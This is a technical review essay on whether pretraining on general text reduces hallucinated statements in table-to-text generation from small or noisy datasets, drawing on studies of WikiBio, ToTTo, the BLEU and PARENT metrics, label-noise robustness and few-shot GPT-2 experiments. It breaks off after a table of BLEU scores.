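# Broad pretraining and factual hallucination on small, noisy datasets

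## What counts as a hallucination when a model describes a table?

Table-to-text generation is the automatic writing of a sentence or passage that reports the contents of a table, infobox or other set of records. For example, a system might turn measurements into a weather forecast, or a catalogue entry into a product description. Neural language models, which came to dominate research on the task in the second half of the 2010s, write fluent text but sometimes state things that the data do not support. This is usually called hallucination, or more literally, grounding error. One proposed remedy is to pretrain the model on a large amount of general text before training it on any tables, in the hope that it will produce fewer unsupported statements when the task data are scarce or unreliable. Whether this works depends partly on what counts as an error, and researchers have counted errors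 in several ways.

### The task and the training

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) treats a table as a set of records, each with an attribute and a value, such as (Born, December 22 1965). In the training data, every table comes with a reference, a human-written text about the same subject. The model must learn from these pairs to write a text $y$ for a new table $x$.

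It writes one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the table and the words so far, so that the probability of the whole text is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make the words of the references more probable, without treating factual words differently from others. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) noted in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* that their training loss penalizes a wrong nationality or occupation no more than a wrong determiner.

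A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn everything, including grammar, from the task data. A pretrained model starts with weights from earlier training on general text, and fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) built two news summarisers with the same Transformer architecture, the standard design for language models, and trained both on the same BBC articles. One started from random weights. The other started with the weights of BERT, a Google model pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and only the links between its input and output halves were random. Any difference in the summaries therefore has to come from the starting weights.

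In practice, the effect of broad pretraining is often hard to isolate. In *Few-shot Natural Language Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a system that phrases a booking assistant's replies. They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model pretrained on web text, trained it further on about 400,000 annotated dialogue examples from other domains, and then fine-tuned it on 50 examples from the target domain (40 for taxis). Comparing this system with a model trained from scratch on those 50 examples cannot separate the benefit of general text from that of the extra dialogue data.

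### Frank Lino's infobox

*Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Wikipedia that shows most of the relevant distinctions. Under the name Frank Lino, the infobox has only three entries: a caption identifying the picture as an FBI surveillance photo, a date of birth (30 October 1938), and a birthplace (Gravesend, Brooklyn, New York, United States).

The reference is the first sentence of Lino's Wikipedia article. It gives his nickname, birth date and borough, describes him as "a Sicilian-American Caporegime in the Bonanno crime family", and says he later became an informant. Whoever wrote it had sources other than the infobox, which contains nothing about the Mafia.

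Tian and colleagues ran this table through a strong baseline, a network with a copy mechanism (a component that can take words directly from the input). It got the name, date and place right but ended with "an American criminal defense attorney", though Lino was never a lawyer. The phrase is loosely related to the "FBI" in the photo caption, but the model may have produced it simply because it is common in English. The model that Tian and colleagues designed to avoid such errors stopped at "an American".

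A text is faithful if the input fully supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. The reference is factual but unfaithful, because nothing in the infobox supports its mention of the Bonanno family. The baseline's sentence is neither factual nor faithful. "An American" is faithful if one allows the inference from a birthplace in Brooklyn, though a strict judge might not.

The remaining combination, faithful but false, occurs when the table itself is wrong. Lebret and colleagues came across a likely case in the infobox of the linguist Frederick Parker-Rhodes, which gave his birth date as 21 November 1914 and his death date as 2 March 1987. The first sentence of the same article gave 21 March 1914 and 21 November 1987. At least one of these sources is wrong, but a model that copies the infobox dates is faithful even if the infobox is wrong.

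Opinions differ on whether an unfaithful but true statement is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in news summaries if they make the summary better, since human summarisers also draw on background knowledge. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, report very low tolerance for them in work on structured data, and say that faithfulness is essential when describing patient records, for example. Low tolerance seems right for tables, because someone who reads a text generated from a medical record needs to know that what the text says is in the record, even if it is true. Faithfulness is therefore the standard here, and factuality is a separate question.

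Grounding errors are also either intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic error misreports something in the table, while an extrinsic error adds something the table neither supports nor contradicts. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a basketball score table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. Giving their record as 18-4 is an intrinsic error. Adding that Houston has won six of its last seven games is an extrinsic error, because the table covers only a single game and the season totals.

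The phrase "criminal defense attorney" counts as extrinsic only because Lino's infobox has no occupation field. If the infobox had listed his occupation as "mobster", the same phrase would have contradicted the input and counted as intrinsic. The distinction matters for pretraining because extrinsic additions can be true, and general text is an obvious source of true ones.

### How references come to contain more than their tables

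Lino's reference is typical of its dataset. Lebret and colleagues built that dataset, WikiBio, by pairing the infobox of each of 728,321 biography articles from the English Wikipedia of September 2015 with the article's first sentence. The pairing was automatic, and no one checked whether the sentence followed from the infobox. On average, a sentence has 26.1 words and punctuation marks, of which 9.5 also occur in the infobox. Many of the others are harmless ("was", "an", commas), so word counts alone do not measure how much unsupported information the sentences contain.

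Dhingra and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each reference mentioned only information that one could infer from its table, and took the majority vote of three workers per pair. They found that 62% of the references diverged, meaning they contained information missing from the input. This has become the standard figure for WikiBio, but it is less certain than its frequent citation suggests, because agreement among the workers was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The workers sometimes differed on what a table reasonably implies, and they probably would have differed on a case like "An American".

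Divergence is the noise that matters most for grounding errors. When a model trains on the Lino pair, the loss pushes up the probability of "Bonanno" after an infobox that offers no basis for it. The model can hardly learn that particular fact as a general rule, but it can learn to state an occupation after the birth date whether or not the table has one. Lebret and colleagues saw something similar in their own system. Parker-Rhodes was a scientist, but his infobox had no field that listed this explicitly, and a version of their model with little access to the rest of the table called him an Australian rules footballer. They attributed this to the model falling back on the most common occupation for someone who has died.

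Noisy references in training data like WikiBio's also make it hard to tell whether an error reflects the data or a weakness of the model. *ToTTo*, a Google blog post by Parikh and Wang (2021), describes a model that turned the infobox of a Belgian footballer, Constant Vanden Stock, into a sentence about an American figure skater.

Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the ambiguity with *ToTTo*, the dataset that the post announces. They collected Wikipedia tables together with sentences that seemed to be about them, and had annotators correct the sentences. An annotator first highlighted the cells that supported the sentence, then deleted every unsupported phrase, replaced pronouns with names where necessary, and fixed the grammar. In one original sentence, a German sprinter ran at the 1995 World Championships after winning a national under-23 title. The table didn't include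 the national title, so the annotator cut it, and the reference now begins "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships".

Deleting unsupported phrases changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 words to 15.9. A phrase counts as supported if the cells or the page and section titles state it directly, or if it follows from them by logical inference, which can include arithmetic and comparison between rows. The resulting training set has about 120,000 pairs and far less divergence than WikiBio. Models trained on it still add unsupported phrases, so divergence cannot be the only cause.

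### How researchers measure the errors

The oldest automatic score in use is BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation. It calculates the proportion of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Scores range from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. BLEU compares the output only with the reference, so if the reference includes information missing from the table, a faithful output loses points for omitting it.

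Dhingra and colleagues show the effect on a drummer, Michael Dahlquist. His reference says that he played "in the Seattle band Silkworm", and his infobox gives his occupation and his birthplace, Seattle, but no band. They scored three possible outputs, identical up to the last few words:

| Ending of the output | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
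| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The sentence that invents a membership in the Grateful Dead gets the highest BLEU score because it shares the wording "in the … band" with the reference. PARENT, the metric that Dhingra and colleagues proposed instead, ranks it last.

PARENT compares the output with the table as well as the reference. It needs an estimate of how far the table supports a given word sequence $g$, and the simpler of its two versions uses plain word overlap: $w(g)$ is the fraction of the words in $g$ that occur anywhere in the table. For sequences of length $n$, precision is then

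$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g} c(g)\,\big[\,r(g) + (1 - r(g))\,w(g)\,\big]}{\sum_{g} c(g)}$$

where $c(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the output and $r(g)$ is the fraction of those occurrences that the reference matches. A sequence found in the reference earns full credit, and any other sequence earns whatever the table gives it. "Grateful Dead" is in neither place and earns 0. "From Seattle" is absent from the reference, but one of its two words is in the infobox, so it earns 0.5. As in BLEU, a geometric average combines the lengths one to four.

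Recall has two parts. Recall against the reference weights each of the reference's sequences by $w(g)$, so that "Silkworm", with a weight of 0, drops out and no output suffers for omitting it. Recall against the table takes each value in the table, finds how many of its words appear in the output in the right order, and averages the fractions. The two combine as

$$E_r = E_r(\text{reference})^{\,1-\lambda} \cdot E_r(\text{table})^{\,\lambda}$$

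with $\lambda$ averaging about 0.6 on WikiBio under the default setting. The final score is the F-score (harmonic mean) of precision and recall, averaged over all test examples.

The word-overlap version of PARENT matched human preferences on WikiBio much better than BLEU did. Across four types of text, from template output to the output of a copying network, its correlation with the human ranking was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BLEU. Across thirteen settings of a single network, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.41. On individual pairs of sentences, though, PARENT picked the one people preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is therefore useful for ranking systems but unreliable for judging a single sentence. Word overlap also misses paraphrases, so "American" gets no credit from Lino's infobox, which has "United States".

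PARENT has another weakness that bears directly on pretraining, which is that it gives full credit to anything in the reference, whether or not the table supports it. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" if the table lacks it. That is reasonable for a model trained only on WikiBio, but less safe for one pretrained on Wikipedia, because its training text may have included the article on Dahlquist. Parikh and colleagues point out that BERT's pretraining data included the unrevised versions of their own test sentences. A model that recalled such a sentence would still score well despite being unfaithful to the table.

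Dialogue researchers use a different measure, the slot error rate. Their input is a short list of items, or slots, that the reply must express. With $p$ missing slots, $q$ redundant ones and $M$ slots in the input, Peng and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{p + q}{M}$$

Suppose the input asks the system to confirm a hotel with the name Hilton and the area centre, so that $M = 2$. The reply "You want the Hilton with free parking" omits the area and adds the parking, so its rate is $(1 + 1)/2$, or 100%. If it also added free breakfast, the rate would be 150%. The rate has no upper limit, and one older network in Peng and colleagues' tests reached 367% on replies about tourist attractions.

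The formula gives omissions and inventions the same weight, so a high rate does not by itself indicate hallucination. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) used a fuller version that counts missed, added, wrong and repeated values separately. In the restaurant descriptions they examined, missing information was the most common fault, and systems that added less tended to omit more. The count also depends on string matching. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) used the same formula earlier, in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, and warned that exact matching cannot handle yes-or-no slots or slots for which the user has no preference.

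Human judgement remains the most direct test. Tian and colleagues showed annotators 500 outputs from each model and asked whether each was faithful, with a single unsupported detail making an output unfaithful. They also asked how many table cells the sentence covered and how fluent it was. Coverage matters because a model can stay faithful by saying very little. If it wrote only sentences like "Frank Lino is a person", it would never make a grounding error. These judgements still share PARENT's loophole, since both Tian and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues let annotators accept a detail that appears in either the table or the reference. Under that rule, a model that somehow produced "Bonanno crime family" for Lino would pass as faithful.

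### The claim, and what "small, noisy data" means

With these terms the claim can take a testable form. Take one architecture and one set of task data $D$. Train one copy from scratch on $D$, fine-tune a pretrained copy on the same $D$, and let $H$ be the share of outputs with at least one grounding error. The basic claim is that

$$H_{\text{pretrained}}(D) < H_{\text{scratch}}(D)$$

with coverage no lower. People who recommend pretraining for small, noisy datasets usually mean something stronger, namely that the gap between the two widens as $D$ gets smaller or noisier. The basic claim could hold everywhere and the stronger one still fail.

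"Small, noisy data" also runs together three conditions that need not occur together: few examples, a narrow domain and divergent references. Parikh and colleagues' comparison of datasets, which grades references as clean or noisy, makes it easy to see them come apart:

| Dataset | Training examples | Domain | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | 583,000 | biographies | noisy |
| RotoWire | 4,900 | basketball reports | noisy |
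| E2E | 50,600 | restaurants | clean |
| ToTTo | 120,000 | any Wikipedia topic | clean |

Only RotoWire, which pairs score tables with published game reports, comes close to combining all three. But it has 4,900 examples, about a hundred times as many as Peng and colleagues used per domain.

A model trained from scratch on few examples may not have learned to form sentences, let alone match them to a table. More data of the same kind would help with this, but even a large dataset can cover a narrow domain. E2E has tens of thousands of examples, all about restaurants. Every combination of slots in its test set also occurs in its training set, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar inputs. The overlap is under 9% in Peng and colleagues' benchmark.

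The case for pretraining is least obvious when references diverge from their tables. WikiBio is already large, and adding more data collected the same way would not change the proportion of divergent references. A model that imitated WikiBio's references perfectly would include unsupported information in about 62% of its sentences. If pretraining makes a model quicker to pick up the patterns in its task data, it could therefore make this problem worse.

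## Why might reading varied text first make a model stick to its data?

A pretrained model might make fewer grounding errors for four separate reasons. It may already write well enough that a few examples can teach it the rest. Its earlier training may substitute for extra task data. It may be slower to learn the mistakes in its references, and it may have fewer false associations between names and facts. These reasons have different implications for when pretraining should help and which errors it should remove. Pretraining could also increase grounding errors, because a model with a better command of English can more easily write a plausible sentence without using the table.

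### A division of labour

Describing a table requires reporting the right entries and writing grammatical sentences around them. In *Few-Shot NLG with Pre-Trained Language Model*, Chen, Eavani and colleagues (2019) argue that a model can learn from a handful of tables how to select and copy entries, and from general text how to write. On this view, some of the grounding errors made by a model trained from scratch on 50 biographies are failures to form a sentence.

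If this is right, the benefit should shrink as the task data grow, since a large dataset can teach grammar by itself. The benefit should also come mostly from the decoder, the half of the model that writes the output, and less from the encoder, which processes the input. A translation experiment allows a check on both points. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation*, started from mBART, a model pretrained on web text in 25 languages. They kept its encoder and decoder, its encoder alone, or only its word embeddings (the vectors that represent words), and gave the remaining parts random weights. They then fine-tuned each version on 610,000 English–German sentence pairs or on the full set of 36.8 million. Two annotators looked for errors in 100 sentences translated from German:

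| Parts kept from pretraining | Mistranslations, small data | Omissions, small data | Mistranslations, large data | Omissions, large data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 45 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Embeddings and encoder | 21 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Embeddings, encoder and decoder | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Pretraining removed far more errors on the smaller dataset, as the argument predicts. Pretraining the encoder cut mistranslations from 45 to 21, and pretraining the decoder as well cut them to 15. Better processing of the input may therefore have mattered more than better writing, although Wang and colleagues did not test the pretrained decoder on its own. A table-to-text model might gain less from a pretrained encoder, because an infobox looks less like ordinary text than a German sentence does. The smaller dataset is also slightly larger than WikiBio's training set, so the result is weak evidence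 about learning from 50 examples.

### Pretraining as extra data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much task data pretraining can replace. At OpenAI, they trained Transformers of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred. Where Python was scarce, it followed a power law:

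$$D_T = k \, (D_F)^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_T$ is the effective data transferred and $D_F$ is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, both in characters. $N$ is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The exponent $\alpha$ is smaller when the two kinds of text are closer, $\beta$ controls the effect of model size, and $k$ sets the overall scale. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted values were $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

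Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, which is about as much text as 2,000 WikiBio sentences. Then

$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \times (3 \times 10^5)^{0.18} \times (4 \times 10^7)^{0.38} \approx 1.9 \times 10^4 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4 \times 10^8$$

By the formula, pretraining helps as much as about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues got a figure of about 1,000 times from the measured curves for the same case, so the formula is only a rough guide.

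With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ grows only by a factor of $10^{0.18}$, or about 1.5, and the multiplier falls from 475 to about 72. These figures illustrate the stronger claim about pretraining, that its advantage grows as the dataset shrinks. But the smallest models did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python, perhaps because pretraining had left their weights in a state that was hard to change.

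However, the law describes prediction loss (how well the model predicts the next word), not grounding. Since the loss treats supported and unsupported words alike, a model could lower it by getting better at guessing occupations that the infobox omits. And if pretraining is equivalent to having 475 times as much WikiBio data, most of the references in that extra data would also diverge from their infoboxes. On this account, pretraining should fix errors caused by too little training on the task, but not errors the model learns from the references.

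Hernandez and colleagues also tested only Python, and their models only continued text, with no separate input to report. The later *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models test loss directly as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples. This avoids the conversion into effective data but has the same limitation for grounding.

### Resistance to random mistakes

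Pretraining might also make a model less likely to learn the errors in its training data. Most of the evidence comes from classification, where researchers can corrupt a known share of the labels and measure the effect.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each set has 50,000 training images, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones, in steps of ten percentage points, and plotted the test error at each step. The area under that curve summarises performance across all noise levels, and lower is better. It was 28.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.4% on CIFAR-100 for networks trained from scratch, and 15.9% and 39.1% for networks pretrained on ImageNet,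 a much larger collection of labelled photographs. When they left 153 related classes out of the ImageNet data, the CIFAR-10 figure was 14.5%, so the gain did not depend on pretraining with similar pictures.

Some of this gain may come from shorter training. The networks that started from scratch trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the pretrained ones trained for 10. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks memorise wrong labels if they train long enough, so when a model learns the task quickly, training can stop before the model learns the mistakes.

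Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar resistance in text. They fine-tuned BERT to identify names in news articles and sort them into types such as places, after shuffling up to half of the labels. BERT first learned the general patterns. Its performance then stayed level for several epochs, while it still did not fit the wrong labels in its training set. Finally, it memorised them. With 30% noise, its validation score during the level period was only 0.9% below the score with clean data.

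When Tänzer and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights, the level phase disappeared and the model fitted more and more of the wrong labels as training continued. Because the architecture was the same, the difference is good evidence that pretraining itself can protect a language model from random label noise.

In other tasks too, models can learn the right pattern before they learn the exceptions. The language models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) learned addition from examples that included wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By training step 4,000, they gave the true answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, and they memorised the wrong answers only later.

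The protection may not come from reading varied text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) reports that first training language models briefly on artificial sequences from random recurrent networks made them more tolerant of noise in the text they trained on next. The relative gain grew with the amount of noise. The experiment concerns noise in pretraining data, so it does not directly explain Tänzer and colleagues' result, but it suggests that some of the resistance could come from suitable starting weights, even ones learned without natural language.

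### Why divergence is harder to ignore

Random errors are easy to ignore because the right answer usually remains the most common one. Suppose a dataset of news articles has four topics, and 70% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other three topics. An article about sport then has a 30% chance of the label "sport" and about a 23% chance of each wrong label. A model that learns these proportions perfectly will still choose "sport".

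In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment on the AG-News dataset, and BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. They then tried news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá labeled by simple rules. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" to texts containing names from a list of African countries and capitals. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy on Hausa fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels.

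The errors did more damage because they followed from the words in the text, so BERT could learn them. Random wrong labels usually had a much higher loss than correct ones, which made them easy to tell apart, but with rule-based errors the losses overlapped and BERT learned wrong and correct labels at similar rates. The comparison is imperfect because the Hausa training set has only 2,045 short texts, compared with 108,000 for AG-News, and there was no model trained from scratch. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that a model that resists random label errors will also resist systematic ones.

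Resistance to random errors has limits too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three pretrained models on reviews labeled positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2, from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2 and from 94.4% to 57.7%, close to chance, for Qwen2. Yet in English-to-French translation, replacing 40% of the references with unrelated sentences lowered Qwen2's BLEU score by only 2.1 points from 44.8, and Llama-2's by 1.6 from 52.0. One likely reason is that flipped labels repeat the same wrong answer for similar reviews, while unrelated sentences have little in common for a model to learn.

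The divergence in references is partly random and partly systematic. Tänzer and colleagues' results suggest that a pretrained model would ignore one-off facts, such as Frank Lino's crime family, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it would learn recurring additions, such as an occupation.

The same resistance could also keep a model from learning from faithful references. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed at least 25 examples of a rare type of name before it began to predict that type, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. In a noisy dataset, a reference that stops at "an American" because the table has no occupation may be one of the rare examples, and a model that ignores rare examples could fail to learn to leave out details missing from the table.

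### One Walter, a pilot

Tian and colleagues point out another danger of small datasets. If the only Walter in the training data is a pilot, a language model may learn "Walter is a pilot" as a fixed phrase. They were describing models trained on the task data and did not suggest pretraining as a remedy, but it might help because a large collection of text contains many Walters with many occupations. The estimated probability that a Walter is a pilot would fall from 1, based on a single Walter, to 0.005 if the text contained a thousand Walters and five were pilots.

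If this reason is correct, pretraining should remove extrinsic errors in which a name or other detail leads the model to state an unrelated fact. It should remove more of them when each name appears only a few times in the task data. None of the experiments described so far tests this directly, but there is a close analogy.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In their training set of 393,000 pairs, the second sentence usually follows from the first when most of its words also appear there. Relying on this overlap can mislead a model. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", even though the first sentence contains every word of the second.

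On a test set built from such cases, BERT trained from scratch scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a larger model pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. Tu and colleagues found that the pretrained models were learning from counterexamples in the training set, which included 727 pairs with full word overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first. When they removed the 6.4% of training pairs that went most strongly against the shortcut, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop.

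In a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, pretraining didn't help BERT with the misleading cases. Pretrained BERT scored 36.1% on them, compared with 40.6% for BERT trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues think the 247 counterexamples they counted in this task were too few for such complex sentences.

In these tests, pretraining helped models use counterexamples in the task data, but the models still needed those counterexamples. The Walter case is more favourable because general text contains other Walters in the kind of sentence the model has to write. But general text rarely pairs an infobox that lacks an occupation with a sentence that leaves the occupation out. A pretrained model might therefore stop calling every Walter a pilot and still give every Walter some occupation.

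BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on the misleading pairs kept rising until around the tenth. Stopping early to avoid memorising noise could therefore end training before the model has learned from the counterexamples.

### Fluency without the table

The opposing argument starts from how a decoder chooses each word. In the type of network that Tian and colleagues review, the choice depends on a sum of two vectors,

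$$v_t = a_t + h_t$$

where $a_t$ carries information from the table and $h_t$ mostly reflects the words written so far. After "criminal defense", the word "attorney" can come almost entirely from $h_t$. Tian and colleagues modified the network so that they could measure how much $a_t$ contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words that the table supported typically scored between 0.6 and 0.9, while stock phrases and hallucinated words scored between 0.2 and 0.5. Pretraining on general text gives the decoder many more phrases that it can complete without the table, so it could increase this kind of error.

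Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, put the idea into a formula. They compared the probability that a translation model gives to the next reference word with the probability from a language model that cannot see the source sentence:

$$\Delta(t) = p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) - p_{\text{LM}}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

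If both models give "attorney" a probability of 0.9, the margin $\Delta(t)$ is zero and the input has contributed nothing to that word. Miao and colleagues changed the training loss to encourage larger margins, and ignored sentence pairs in which too many words had a negative margin. BLEU rose by 0.63 to 1.50 points on three language pairs, and human judges found the translations more adequate and more fluent.

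Among the pairs that Miao and colleagues discarded, the reference usually did not match its source when more than half of its words had a negative margin. In one case, the source was a Chinese sentence about twins with different personalities, and the "translation" was a question about how somebody's mother kept the peace between two men. The margin could therefore also help to find divergent references. However, Miao and colleagues did not start from a model pretrained on general text, so their results show that relying on fluency can cause errors, but not that pretraining makes the problem worse.

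Wang and colleagues' mBART experiment does compare the two. They masked random spans of the source sentences and counted a hallucination whenever a previously acceptable translation changed into something almost unrelated. After fine-tuning on the smaller dataset, the English-to-German rate was 2.4% when only the embeddings were pretrained, 0.5% when the encoder was too, and 15.5% when the decoder was as well. When they inserted one token at the start of the source sentence, the rates were 0.5%, 0.5% and 7.8%. The version with the pretrained decoder also gave higher probabilities to random German sentences unrelated to the source.

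For German to English, the direction the annotators had checked, the rate under masking rose from 1.3% to 4.9% with full pretraining. The same pretraining had cut mistranslations of undamaged sentences from 45 to 15. Pretraining can therefore make a model more accurate when the input is complete but less reliable when part of it is missing.

The size of the effect may be specific to mBART, which was pretrained to restore text with masked spans. The model might restore a masked sentence in its original language instead of translating it, and the test would count the result as a hallucination even if nothing in it was invented. Wang and colleagues also found that adding some damaged sentences to the fine-tuning data cut the English-to-German hallucination rate from 15.5% to 5.7%, with no loss of BLEU.

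A decoder given a sparse infobox, such as Frank Lino's, may be in a similar position, with little input and a strong prior over what comes next. If so, pretraining should help most with reporting the entries a table has, and could make the model fill in missing entries more often.

But a stronger language model evidently does not have to invent more when the input is poor. In the speech recognition study *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), researchers masked 30% of each recording and counted the words each system inserted. Whisper-small, whose decoder learned from transcribed speech, inserted 51,797, while a system with a Qwen3 language model as its decoder inserted 1,353. Most of Whisper's insertions were endless repetitions, but even without them it inserted more than five times as many words as the Qwen3 system. The language model may not be the cause, however, because the two systems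 also differ in size, in training and in how they compress the audio.

Recent theory supports the opposing argument under restrictive assumptions. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a prompt $z$ that supports an answer $y^*$, while a more common association from pretraining suggests another answer, $y_s$. If $\pi^*$ and $\pi_s$ are the frequencies of the two associations in the pretraining text, their theorem implies roughly that

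$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*}$$

For example, a prompt might say that a physicist did not formulate special relativity and ask whether he was Einstein or Fermi. The model may answer "Einstein" because text about special relativity often mentions Einstein. But the theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model disregards the evidence in the prompt. Fine-tuning on tables is meant to make the model use that evidence.

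Hu and colleagues also tested current models on 2,925 questions of this type. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two people and then gave a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, and the models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the decisive fact alone. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) likewise examines cases where models produce a probable sequence of words instead of a less probable correct answer. Broad pretraining may remove the accidental association between Walter and pilots, but it adds others that are much stronger because they occur so often.

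Results on structured data fit the idea that pretraining affects the two types of grounding error differently. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) reports the average number of errors per output, separating statements that contradict the input from statements that can't be checked against it. Three large models with 32 billion weights made between 0.14 and 0.50 incorrect statements per output, while the best small model, with 1.7 billion weights and training on a larger model's outputs, made 1.13. But the small model made only 0.05 uncheckable statements per output, fewer than the large models without fine-tuning on the task and about the same as a large model with it. All of these models were pretrained, so the results don't show how a model trained from scratch would compare.

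## With only dozens or hundreds of examples, do pretrained models make fewer errors?

Two early studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on a few dozen to a few hundred examples and reported far fewer errors than older networks made. Neither shows how much of the improvement came from pretraining. One retrained the same network without the pretrained weights but did not count that version's errors, while the other counted errors but compared different architectures. Later experiments partly answer this question, and in one of them pretraining on plain text gave no benefit with 100 examples.

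### A switch for copying

Chen and colleagues designed their system around the division of labour between copying facts and writing sentences. GPT-2 served as the decoder, and a switch controlled how far each word came from the table instead of from GPT-2. At step $t$ the switch has the value

$$p_{\text{copy}} = \text{sigmoid}(W_c c_t + W_s s_t + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here $c_t$ is a summary of the table, weighted towards the entries that currently have the model's attention. $s_t$ is the decoder's internal state and $x_t$ its latest input. Training adjusts $W_c$, $W_s$, $W_x$ and $b$, and the sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of a word $w$ is then

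$$P(w) = p_{\text{copy}} \, A(w) + (1 - p_{\text{copy}}) \, G(w)$$

where $A(w)$ is the share of attention on $w$ in the table and $G(w)$ is the probability from GPT-2. If $p_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.9, a table word with 80% of the attention gets a probability of at least 0.72, even if GPT-2 gives it almost none.

A network normally needs a lot of data to learn when to copy. Chen and colleagues had 500 examples at most, so they trained the switch directly. They matched each reference against its table to find the words that the table also contained, and added a penalty for a low $p_{\text{copy}}$ at those positions:

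$$L = L_c + \lambda \sum_{j \in M} (1 - p_{\text{copy}}^{\,j})$$

$L_c$ is the usual loss, $M$ is the set of matched positions, and $\lambda$ was 0.7. The penalty needed a $\lambda$ this large because GPT-2 started with pretrained weights while the encoder and the attention started with random ones. The sum covers only words in the table, so it doesn't discourage GPT-2 from generating an occupation when the infobox has none, as happened with Frank Lino.

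### The same network without pretraining

Chen and colleagues trained on 50 to 500 Wikipedia infoboxes about people, books or songs. As a control, they trained the same architecture with random weights in place of GPT-2's. They also trained a smaller recurrent network with the same switch, which had no pretraining except for its word embeddings. These are the BLEU scores on biographies:

| Model | 50 examples | 100 | 200 | 500 |
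|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 15.6 | 17.8 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-2 architecture, from scratch | 6.6 | 11.5 | 15.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2 architecture, pretrained | 25.7 | 29.5 | 36.1 | 41.7 |

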